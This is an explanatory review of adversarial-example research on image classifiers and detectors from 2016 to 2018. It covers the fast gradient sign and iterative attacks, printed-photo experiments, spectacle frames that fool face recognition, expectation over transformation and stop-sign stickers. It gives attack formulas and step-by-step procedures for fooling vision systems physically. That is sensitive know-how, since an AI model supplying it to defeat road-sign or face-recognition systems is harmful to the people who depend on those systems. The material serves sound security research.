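# Google Brain's work on physical adversarial examples, adversarial patches and reprogramming

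## What are adversarial examples, and what was known about them by mid-2016?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine learning model make a mistake. In the standard illustration, an attacker changes the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to notice, and a model that had recognised the panda now labels the image a gibbon. Adversarial examples also exist for malware detectors and speech recognisers, but most research has used images.

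Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, worked with outside collaborators to extend the study of adversarial examples beyond small changes to digital files. They printed adversarial images and photographed them, and designed a sticker that determines a classifier's output regardless of what else is in the scene. They also made image classifiers perform tasks they weren't trained for, and tested whether adversarial images mislead people.

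### How a classifier turns pixels into an answer

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. The network that recurs most often in this work is Inception v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. It takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 numbers. Many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions reduce these to 1,000 scores, one per class, known as logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

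p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the yearly competition built on it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, list 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for the competition. Some of the classes are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog. On ordinary validation photographs, Inception v3's first answer is wrong 21.2% of the time, and the right label is missing from its five most probable answers 5.6% of the time. An attack therefore has to be judged against these error rates, or tested only on photographs that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

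To train such a network, engineers need a measure of how wrong it is on a given image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, J(X, y) = −log p(y|X), where X is the image and y its correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each number it depends on. Training computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Both calculations use backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the output, so a training program already has the machinery an attack needs.

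### The fast method, and why tiny changes add up

Most of these attacks can change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation size, which is measured on the 0 to 255 scale unless stated otherwise. This limit is called a max-norm or L∞ bound. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and every value in the image can change by that much at once.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to spend the budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

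X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

Here ∇J is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only its sign for each pixel value. Every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and the attack takes one pass of backpropagation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call it the fast method in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*.

The effect is easy to calculate for a purely linear classifier. Suppose its "gibbon" score minus its "panda" score is a weighted sum of the 268,203 pixel values, and each weight is either +0.00003 or −0.00003. For one photograph, the panda score is higher by 4, which the softmax turns into odds of about 55 to 1 for panda. Let ε, the size of the change to each pixel value, be 1, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The attacker adds 1 to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracts 1 from the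 rest. Each change shifts the difference towards gibbon by only 0.00003, but together they shift it by 268,203 × 0.00003, or about 8, so the gibbon score is now higher by about 4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the difference by less than 0.02. In general, the attacker's shift is εmn, for n inputs with an average weight of magnitude m, so it grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same.

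Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. With an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fast method gave one neural network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The group took this as evidence for the linear explanation, but that inference has not held up well. Networks of this type divide the space of possible images into regions, and the output is exactly linear only within a region. The argument therefore requires a normal input and its fast-method counterpart to fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the path between them is more nonlinear than a path in a random direction. The sum above is thus exact for linear classifiers and at best a rough guide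 for deep ones. The fast method can still work on deep networks because it needs only a gradient that points in a useful direction.

### What counts as an adversarial example

The definition allows the change to be visible, as it is with the sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) call the belief that it must be invisible a common misunderstanding. They point out that such a requirement would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition, since an image that changes what a person reports must change what the person perceives.

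A mistake is harder to define, because an altered photograph may no longer be a photograph of any real object, in which case it strictly has no true class. By convention, Elsayed and colleagues treat the label that people gave the original picture as correct, assuming that a small perturbation cannot change what the picture shows.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. On ImageNet, that can be a minor error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker, such as labelling the dog an aeroplane. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, later set a goal that fits neither category. The attacker makes the network perform a new task, without needing to work out the right output for each image.

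Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights, and can compute gradients directly. The fast method, in its basic form, is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, distinguish black-box attackers who can send the model inputs and observe its outputs from those who cannot. Attackers without this access can only build images that fool most models and hope that they also fool the target.

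### Transfer and ensemble attacks

That hope is reasonable because adversarial examples tend to transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. The most systematic evidence available in mid-2016 came from Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They trained several types of classifier on MNIST and tested each one's adversarial examples on the others. A decision tree, which has no gradient to attack, was fooled by 87.42% of the images made against logistic regression, a simple linear model. Deep networks were the most resistant to examples made on other types of model, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. But when two deep networks were trained on separate portions of the data, at least 49% of the adversarial examples made on one also fooled the other.

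Papernot and colleagues then used transfer against commercial services. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a substitute model on the answers, and built adversarial examples against the substitute. The Amazon classifier got 96.19% of them wrong, and a classifier hosted by Google got 88.94% wrong. However, most experiments on transfer up to then had used small images and few classes, so it was unclear how far the results would carry over to ImageNet.

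In November 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how well adversarial examples transferred between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted examples transferred readily, and networks that had not been used to make them classified only 5% to 39% correctly. Targeted examples rarely transferred, producing the chosen label on another network in 0% to 4% of cases. To improve this, Liu and colleagues proposed the ensemble attack, which optimises one image against several models at once, because an image that fools all of them probably exploits something that other models share. Images made against four of the networks produced the chosen label on the fifth in 11% to 46% of cases. These images were also more heavily altered, with a typical change of about 30 per pixel value, compared with about 23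 for the single-model attack. However, larger changes had not helped the single-model attack, which suggests that most of the improvement came from using more models.

The same experiments are evidence against an early explanation of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to perturbations aligning with the models' weights, because different models learn similar weights. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another. The networks' decision boundaries did align in the slices of image space that they plotted.

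### Adversarial training

The main defence known by 2016 was adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, so that it resists them. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with an average of two terms:

½ · J(X, y) + ½ · J(X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y)), y)

They recomputed the adversarial half throughout training, so that the examples targeted the current version of the model. On MNIST the error rate against the fast method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbations. The hardened network's wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4%. This test used the same attack as the training, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues later named overfitting to the training attack as a key drawback of adversarial training.

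### The people and the order of the works

Six pieces of work make up the main line from 2016 to 2018.

| Date | Work | Subject | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | Printed and photographed adversarial images | Google Brain; OpenAI |
| October 2016 | First CleverHans report | A software library of attacks and defences | OpenAI; Penn State |
| 2017 | NIPS competition, with a report by Kurakin and colleagues in 2018 | Rival attacks and defences | Google Brain as organiser; entrants from many institutions |
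| December 2017 | Brown and colleagues | The adversarial patch | Google |
| February 2018 | Elsayed and colleagues | Effects on human viewers | Google Brain; Stanford; UC Berkeley; Penn State |
| June 2018 | Elsayed and colleagues | Adversarial reprogramming | Google Brain |

"Google Brain's work" is therefore a loose label. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote five of the six papers and was at Google when he published the fast method in 2014, but the physical-world paper and the first CleverHans report both list him at OpenAI. On the physical-world paper, only his co-authors Alexey Kurakin and Samy Bengio are listed at Google Brain. A later edition of the CleverHans report, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), lists Goodfellow at Google Brain among 26 authors from 17 institutions. The patch paper gives only google.com addresses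 for its authors, but the same edition of the CleverHans report lists two of them, Tom Brown and Aurko Roy, at Google Brain.

The NIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, became NeurIPS in 2018, and in 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind.

### The digital-file assumption

Nearly all earlier research on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker inputs a digital file and so controls every number that goes into the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio set out to test this assumption. It is realistic when someone uploads a picture to a website or tries to get a message past a spam filter, but not when the input comes from the camera of a robot, a surveillance system or a phone app. In those cases the attacker can at most put something in front of the lens, and the angle, distance and light also affect the numbers that reach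 the network.

There was good reason to doubt that adversarial examples would survive being printed or photographed. In the panda example, the classifier goes from 58% confidence in "panda" to 99% in "gibbon", according to slides from the University of Toronto. The perturbation is smaller than one step of the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so a standard image file cannot store it, as Elsayed and colleagues note in their study of human viewers. A change that small might well be lost in a printer or the sensor of a cheap camera.

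A few people had already attacked systems through their sensors by other means. Kurakin and colleagues cite recordings that phones interpret as voice commands, and the old trick of holding up a photograph of an authorised user to a face recognition camera. They also mention an informal trial by Dileep George, who photographed images that showed no real object but were built to make a network report a particular class. The images still worked when photographed. The closest parallel was a study by Sharif and colleagues, who printed patterned spectacle frames that defeat face recognition. They submitted it to a conference before the physical-world paper came out, but it was made public afterwards. They could alter only the pixels on the frames, but by as much as they liked, and they tuned the patterns to survive printing. Nobody had yet measured how well small changes spread over a whole image,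 without such tuning, would work on a network that saw the image through a camera.

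## Do adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed?

Many of them do. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and ran the photographs through Inception v3. With the fast method at ε = 16, the network's top prediction was correct for 36.4% of the adversarial photographs, compared with 79.8% of photographs of the unaltered pictures. Two other attacks were more effective than the fast method on digital files but less effective once the images were printed and photographed.

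### Attacks that take many small steps

The fast method takes little computation but is fairly weak. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a companion study of attacks and defences on ImageNet, reports that it raised the error rate of Inception v3 to between 63% and 69%, and that larger values of ε hardly raised it further. In their physical-world paper, the same three researchers introduced two attacks that take many small steps instead.

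The basic iterative method repeats the fast method:

X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)) }

Here α is the step size. The clip function resets any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one unit. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so the attack can account for curvature in the loss, whereas the fast method computes the gradient only once, at the original image.

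They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ε steps, so the rule leaves a few extra steps for corrections without making the experiments too slow. Madry and colleagues developed the method further in 2017 under the name projected gradient descent, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

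Both the fast method and the basic iterative method are untargeted, so on ImageNet they may produce only minor errors. To get more striking ones, Kurakin and colleagues designed the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker first asks the network which class it considers least probable for the original picture, and calls that class y_LL. The update then becomes

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_LL)) }

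The minus sign makes the steps lower the loss for y_LL, which raises its probability. In a well-trained network, the least probable class is usually unrelated to the picture, so a successful attack produces a glaring mistake. An attacker could target any other class by substituting it for y_LL.

On digital files, the least-likely-class method is the most effective of the three. In the companion study, it reduced Inception v3's top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the first answer is right) to 0.7% at ε = 16, compared with 25.9% for the basic iterative method and about 37% for the fast method.

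### From file to paper and back

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean pictures and their adversarial versions on the same sheets, with QR codes in the corners, using a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch. They did not adjust the images to make the adversarial effect withstand printing and photography. One of them then photographed each sheet by hand with a Nexus 5x phone. A program located the QR codes, corrected for the camera angle, and cut out each picture as a square of the original size.

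The researchers deliberately did not control the light, angle or distance, but the conditions were still mild. The room had normal indoor lighting, and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the method seems to work only in limited settings like these.

The researchers ran the experiment in two ways for each attack and each value of ε. In the average case, they drew 102 validation images at random to estimate how often an attack succeeds when the attacker can't choose the image. In the prefiltered case, where the attacker can choose, they used 102 images for which Inception v3 classified the clean file correctly and the adversarial file wrongly, with the right label missing even from its top five predictions. The network also had to give its top prediction a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker with white-box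 access can run these checks before printing.

### How many images survived

The percentages below are top-1 accuracies, except for the destruction rate, so a low accuracy means a successful attack.

| Attack | ε | Clean photos | Adversarial files | Adversarial photos | Destruction rate | Adversarial photos, prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
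| Fast | 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |

The accuracy on photographs mixes the effect of the attack with ordinary mistakes and with mistakes that the camera causes. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate, which follows only the images on which the attack had worked as a file. Let C be 1 if the network classifies an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the transformation, here printing and photographing. With X as the clean image and X′ as the adversarial one, the rate is

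d = Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′)) · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′))

The rate covers only images that the network got right when clean and wrong when adversarial. It is the share of these that the network got right again after the transformation. For the fast method at ε = 16, the rate of 12.5% fits 6 images out of 48. For the least-likely-class method, the rate of 72.2% fits 52 out of 72.

For the fast method, the network's accuracy was nearly identical on the adversarial files (36.3%) and their photographs (36.4%). Six images recovered when photographed, but the network classified about as many others correctly as files and incorrectly as photographs. The camera causes some errors on its own. On the clean pictures in this condition, accuracy fell from 85.3% for the files to 79.8% for the photographs.

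In the prefiltered case, the destruction rate equals the accuracy on the adversarial photographs. Before printing, the network classified every clean file correctly and every adversarial file incorrectly, so the formula's denominator is just the number of images. An attacker who used the fast method at ε = 16 and chose suitable pictures in advance fooled the network in about 95% of photographs.

With about 100 images per condition, chance can affect the percentages considerably. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). The percentages for the fast method at ε = 16 fit 99 images, so some photographs are evidently missing. For p = 0.364 and n = 99, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 46%. The interval for the clean photographs is about 72% to 88%. The two don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain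 the main result. The destruction rates are based on fewer images, but their intervals, about 6% to 25% for the fast method and 61% to 81% for the least-likely-class method, don't overlap either.

Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Each condition used a fresh random set of pictures, and accuracy on the clean files alone ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% between sets. The difference between 49.0% and 48.0% for the basic iterative method at the two values of ε therefore isn't meaningful. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class method had no measurable effect after printing, since accuracy was 75.8% on the adversarial photographs and 76.8% on the clean ones, a difference of one photograph.

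### Why the weaker attack survives better

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods exploit subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Part of the reason may be that these methods make smaller changes overall, leaving a weaker pattern for the camera to pick up. The fast method changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, whereas an iterative attack may raise a value in one step and lower it in the next, so many values end up changed by much less than ε.

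The iterative attacks also produce images tailored to one particular network. In the companion study, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial image files on one copy of Inception v3 and tested the successful ones on a second copy, which differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. At ε = 16, the second copy misclassified 56% of the images made with the fast method, 46% of those made with the basic iterative method, and 13% of those made with the least-likely-class method. The methods rank in the same order for survival on paper. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative attacks might overfit, finding over many steps a pattern that suits the exact weights of the target but doesn't affect a slightly different network. Such a precise pattern could plausibly also fail when the network stays the same but the pixel values change slightly. Later researchers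 added momentum to the steps to improve transfer between networks.

In the prefiltered case, the attacker printed only images that had already fooled the network with high confidence. This helped the attacker with the fast method but, surprisingly, made the iterative methods less effective. At ε = 16, prefiltering raised the network's accuracy on the photographs from 49.0% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method and from 60.0% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values, which are lost when the image is photographed.

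This is plausible, but the filter also removed every picture that the network had misclassified to begin with, which left easier ones. For the basic iterative method, accuracy on the clean photographs rose from 72.9% to 93.3%. The attack lowered accuracy relative to clean photographs by 33 points in the prefiltered case and 24 in the average case, so it did more damage after filtering. For the least-likely-class method, the reductions were small, at 8 and 11 points respectively. The destruction rate, which excludes pictures that the network got wrong from the start, also rose for both methods. This supports the explanation based on delicate patterns, though some of the rise may come from the pictures being easier to recognise. A cleaner test would compare confident and less confident attacks on the same pictures.

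### Which distortions do the damage

Printing, photographing and cropping combine several simpler distortions. Kurakin and colleagues applied these one at a time to digital files, using the same 1,000 validation images throughout and an ε of 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the adversarial images made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% of the images made with the iterative methods. Images made with the fast method again survived most often, and no distortion destroyed every adversarial image.

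This pattern makes sense if the attack lies in the differences between neighbouring pixels. Brightening a picture adds roughly the same amount to every pixel, which leaves those differences intact. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, so a rise in one cancels a fall in the next.

The size of the perturbation also matters. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, released a few weeks after the first version of the physical-world paper, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, another ImageNet network, with the fast method and saved the images as JPEG files. The network's top label for each unaltered picture had an average probability of about 0.6. An attack with ε = 1 cut this to below 0.15, and JPEG compression brought it back to just over 0.4. At ε = 5 and ε = 10, compression hardly helped. They also randomly shuffled the changes that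 compression makes to an image between pixels and added them to the adversarial image. This did not help, so the repair depends on where compression makes its changes as well as on how large they are.

In October, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) took a more sceptical view in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*. They imitated a scanner by shifting, blurring, cropping and adding noise to adversarial versions of MNIST digits. Their network had misclassified all 10,000 images made with the fast method. It classified 79.7% correctly after the simulated scan and 99.2% after conversion to pure black and white, a routine step in reading documents. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

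Much of the disagreement comes from how each group built its images. Graese and colleagues raised ε only until the network's answer changed, so each image lay just across the boundary between two answers, where almost any disturbance could push it back. Kurakin and colleagues used the full ε for every image. Digits are also a special case because they are nearly black and white, so a program can remove intermediate greys without losing the digit, which it can't do with a colour photograph. The sceptical result therefore applies to minimal attacks on scanned text, made by someone who has not planned for the scanner.

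### Does the attacker's chosen label survive?

A destruction rate below 100% shows that some photographs still fool the network, but not that the network makes the *intended* mistake. A computer scientist from outside the field asked whether it does in a 2016 commentary, *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”*, and could not find an answer in the original paper. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to pass as a particular person or have one road sign read as another.

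In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with an iterative method that targeted the least likely label for each of 102 ImageNet pictures. They printed the images and photographed them from straight ahead with an iPhone. Their ε of 30 was almost twice the largest value in the original experiment. The network gave the target label to all the adversarial image files but to none of the photographs, 69% of which it labeled correctly. Raising ε to 70, which made the noise hard to miss, reduced the share of photographs labeled correctly to 45%, but only about 1% received the target label.

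Jan and colleagues trained a neural network on 200 pairs of digital images and photographs of their prints to predict how a picture would look after being printed and photographed. They then optimised the attack on the predicted photograph, under simulated rotations and changes of scale. With the same ε of 30, the chosen label was the classifier's top prediction in 91% of photographs. Using only the simulated rotations and changes of scale, a method known as expectation over transformation, gave 78%. The failure of the plain iterative attack is therefore poor evidence of what a better-prepared attacker can do.

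Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used a real printer and camera while generating the adversarial images. They copied the original set-up with six ImageNet pictures, a colour laser printer and an iPhone, and used ResNet-50, another standard network. At each step they printed the current images, photographed the sheet and computed the loss on the photographs. Because no one can compute a gradient through a printer, they applied the gradient from the photograph to the digital file, as if the two were the same picture. This works because a brighter pixel in the file generally gives a brighter pixel in the photograph.

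The network recognised five of the six clean pictures, both as files and on paper. An ordinary iterative attack at ε = 4 fooled it on all six files, but the network still classified three of the printed versions correctly. When the attack took the printer and camera into account, the network got all six printed versions wrong at the same ε. It classified three of those six images correctly as files, so the attack was tuned to the printed versions. Six pictures are too few for a reliable success rate, and the attacker needs repeated access to a similar printer and camera. But the experiment shows that an attack can still work after printing with an ε well below 16.

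### The phone app

All of these attacks assume white-box access to the network. In a November 2016 revision, Kurakin and colleagues added a black-box demonstration. They used Inception v3 to make adversarial images, printed them, and held them in front of a phone running the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source app that classifies the camera's images. The app used a differently trained model. It recognised a clean print of a washing machine as a "washer", but mislabelled the versions with ε = 4 and ε = 8.

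The attack had to fool an unknown model and still work after the image was photographed, two obstacles that researchers had mostly studied separately. Kurakin and colleagues tried only a few images and gave no success rate, so their demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it works.

### The printed glasses, and who was first

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames meant to let the wearer fool a face recognition camera, either by going unrecognised, which they called dodging, or by passing as somebody else. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image and cost about 22 cents to print.

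To impersonate a target t, they searched for the pattern r that minimises

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over many photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one pose. Because glasses slip, they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees during the search. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of colour, which a camera can capture. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer can't produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms. They also measured how their printer distorted each colour and corrected for it.

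Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two face recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143, both including the wearers. Dodging worked in at least 97% of photographs in five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth it worked in 80%, and only after the researchers had enlarged the frames. Impersonation results varied more. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.9% of photographs, and three other pairings succeeded in 88% or more, but for the last two the success rate was only about 16%. Many real systems reject matches below a confidence threshold. With such a threshold, the Jovovich rate fell to 48.5% and the rates for the two weakest pairings fell to zero. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, and the researchers had white-box access to the networks. The researchers also fooled Face++,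 a commercial service, without such access, but only with digital images.

Sharif and colleagues doubted that small changes spread over a whole face would work in practice. Their digital attacks of this kind changed each pixel by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. However, Kurakin and colleagues found that perturbations of at most 16 often survived being printed and photographed with a phone, even though they were smaller than that error. The average size of the error is a poor guide to its effect, because random errors largely cancel out while the attacker's changes add up, and an overall shift in colour resembles the changes in brightness that adversarial images tolerate well. The doubt may still be justified for changes as small as 1.7, since at ε = 2 the fast method lowered accuracy on photographs only from 65.7% to 54.5%.

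Kurakin and colleagues describe their project and Sharif and colleagues' glasses paper, *Accessorize to a Crime*, as concurrent. Submissions to CCS 2016, the security conference that accepted the glasses paper, were due on 23 May 2016. Kurakin and colleagues posted their paper on 8 July, and the conference published the glasses paper on 24 October. Neither group was the first to fool a camera. Sharif and colleagues cite earlier attacks on face recognition that used makeup and 3D-printed masks.

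*Adversarial camera stickers* credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first demonstration of attacks in the real world. That is correct by publication date, if "attacks" means adversarial examples computed against an image classifier. They were also the first to measure how often ordinary adversarial examples, without any special preparation, still work when photographed. Sharif and colleagues were the first to show that a person could wear an adversarial pattern and be identified as someone the attacker chose.

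## Do physical attacks survive changes of distance and angle?

Ordinary adversarial images usually stop working when the distance or angle changes. An attacker who plans for many viewpoints can make an object that fools a known model from most of them, but the changes have to be large enough for people to see. Production cars have been harder to fool than models tested on their own, perhaps partly because many cars store a sign in memory after recognising it.

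### The case for not worrying

Kurakin and colleagues photographed their prints from roughly straight ahead. As a car approaches a road sign, however, its camera records the sign at distances and angles that change within seconds. Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested how well attacks work under these changes in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). Their main target was YOLO, a widely used object detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector finds the separate objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it.

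They photographed stop signs from a car window, altered 100 of the pictures to hide the sign from YOLO, and printed the results on A4 paper. For the fast method, they set ε to 51, more than three times the largest value in the 2016 photo experiment. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
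|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Basic iterative method | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS (searches for a small change that works) | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The destruction rates are consistent with counting only the signs that YOLO detected in an unaltered print from the same distance. If so, the basic iterative method still hid 44 of 65 signs at 0.5 metres, but only 4 of 28 at 1.5 metres.

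Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, with a camera on the windscreen recording two frames per second. In one run, YOLO misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames. Otherwise its results for altered and unaltered signs were similar, though the paper gives no frame counts. Lu and colleagues inferred that an attack works only from a narrow range of distances, so a car could take a majority vote over recent frames and still stop. Their preliminary conclusion was that we "might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

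The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few detections left to prevent at that distance. The attack was also designed to suppress YOLO's entire output, including boxes unrelated to the sign, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this may have weakened it. One result suggested that an attack can survive at a distance. They used the fast method to alter 30 signs against a separate traffic-sign classifier, and YOLO detected 47% of these at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered versions. They attributed this to coarser patterns, which a camera can pick up from further away. Above all, none of the three attacks accounts for more than one viewpoint.

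### Optimising over many viewpoints

OpenAI replied about a week later with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), which conceded that enlarging an ordinary adversarial image by 0.2% was enough to weaken it. But OpenAI also optimised a picture of a cat over random changes of scale, and the result fooled Inception v3 at every scale in the chosen range.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the general method, expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′ that maximises log P(y*|x′), where y* is the label the attacker wants. Athalye and colleagues instead choose a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of scale or lighting, and maximise

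E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

Here E is the average over transformations drawn from T. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label in the transformed image. The second penalises visible differences from the original image x, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

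The attacker can't compute this average exactly, so each step of the optimisation estimates it from a sample:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current image and run the results through the network.
3. Use backpropagation, through both the network and the transformation, to find how each pixel of the untransformed image should change to help in that view.
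4. Average these gradients, take a small step, and start again with newly drawn transformations.

Changes that help from most angles build up over the steps, while averaging largely cancels out those that help from one angle and hurt from another.

The same method works for solid objects. Here x is the colour pattern on the object's surface, and each transformation renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step, reusing up to 32 from the previous step because rendering is slow. They also simulated camera noise, uneven lighting and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

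Inception v3 was tested on 100 photographs, taken from all around, of a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and recognised a turtle in 2. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, it answered espresso in 59 photographs and baseball in 10. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

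The turtle shows that an attack can survive changes of angle, but it is much weaker evidence about distance. In the simulation, the camera's distance varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, a ratio of 1.2. Seen from a car, a sign grows eightfold as the car approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. Athalye and colleagues also found that covering a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. And because Inception v3 is a classifier, the test did not require finding the turtle in a busy scene.

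### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) addressed distance directly in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), also averages over many views, but includes real photographs of signs from different distances and angles because simulations can miss physical effects. A mask confines the changes to a few stickers. To place the stickers, the researchers first optimise changes across the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. These changes concentrate where the classifier is most sensitive, and the researchers then compute the final pattern for stickers in those places.

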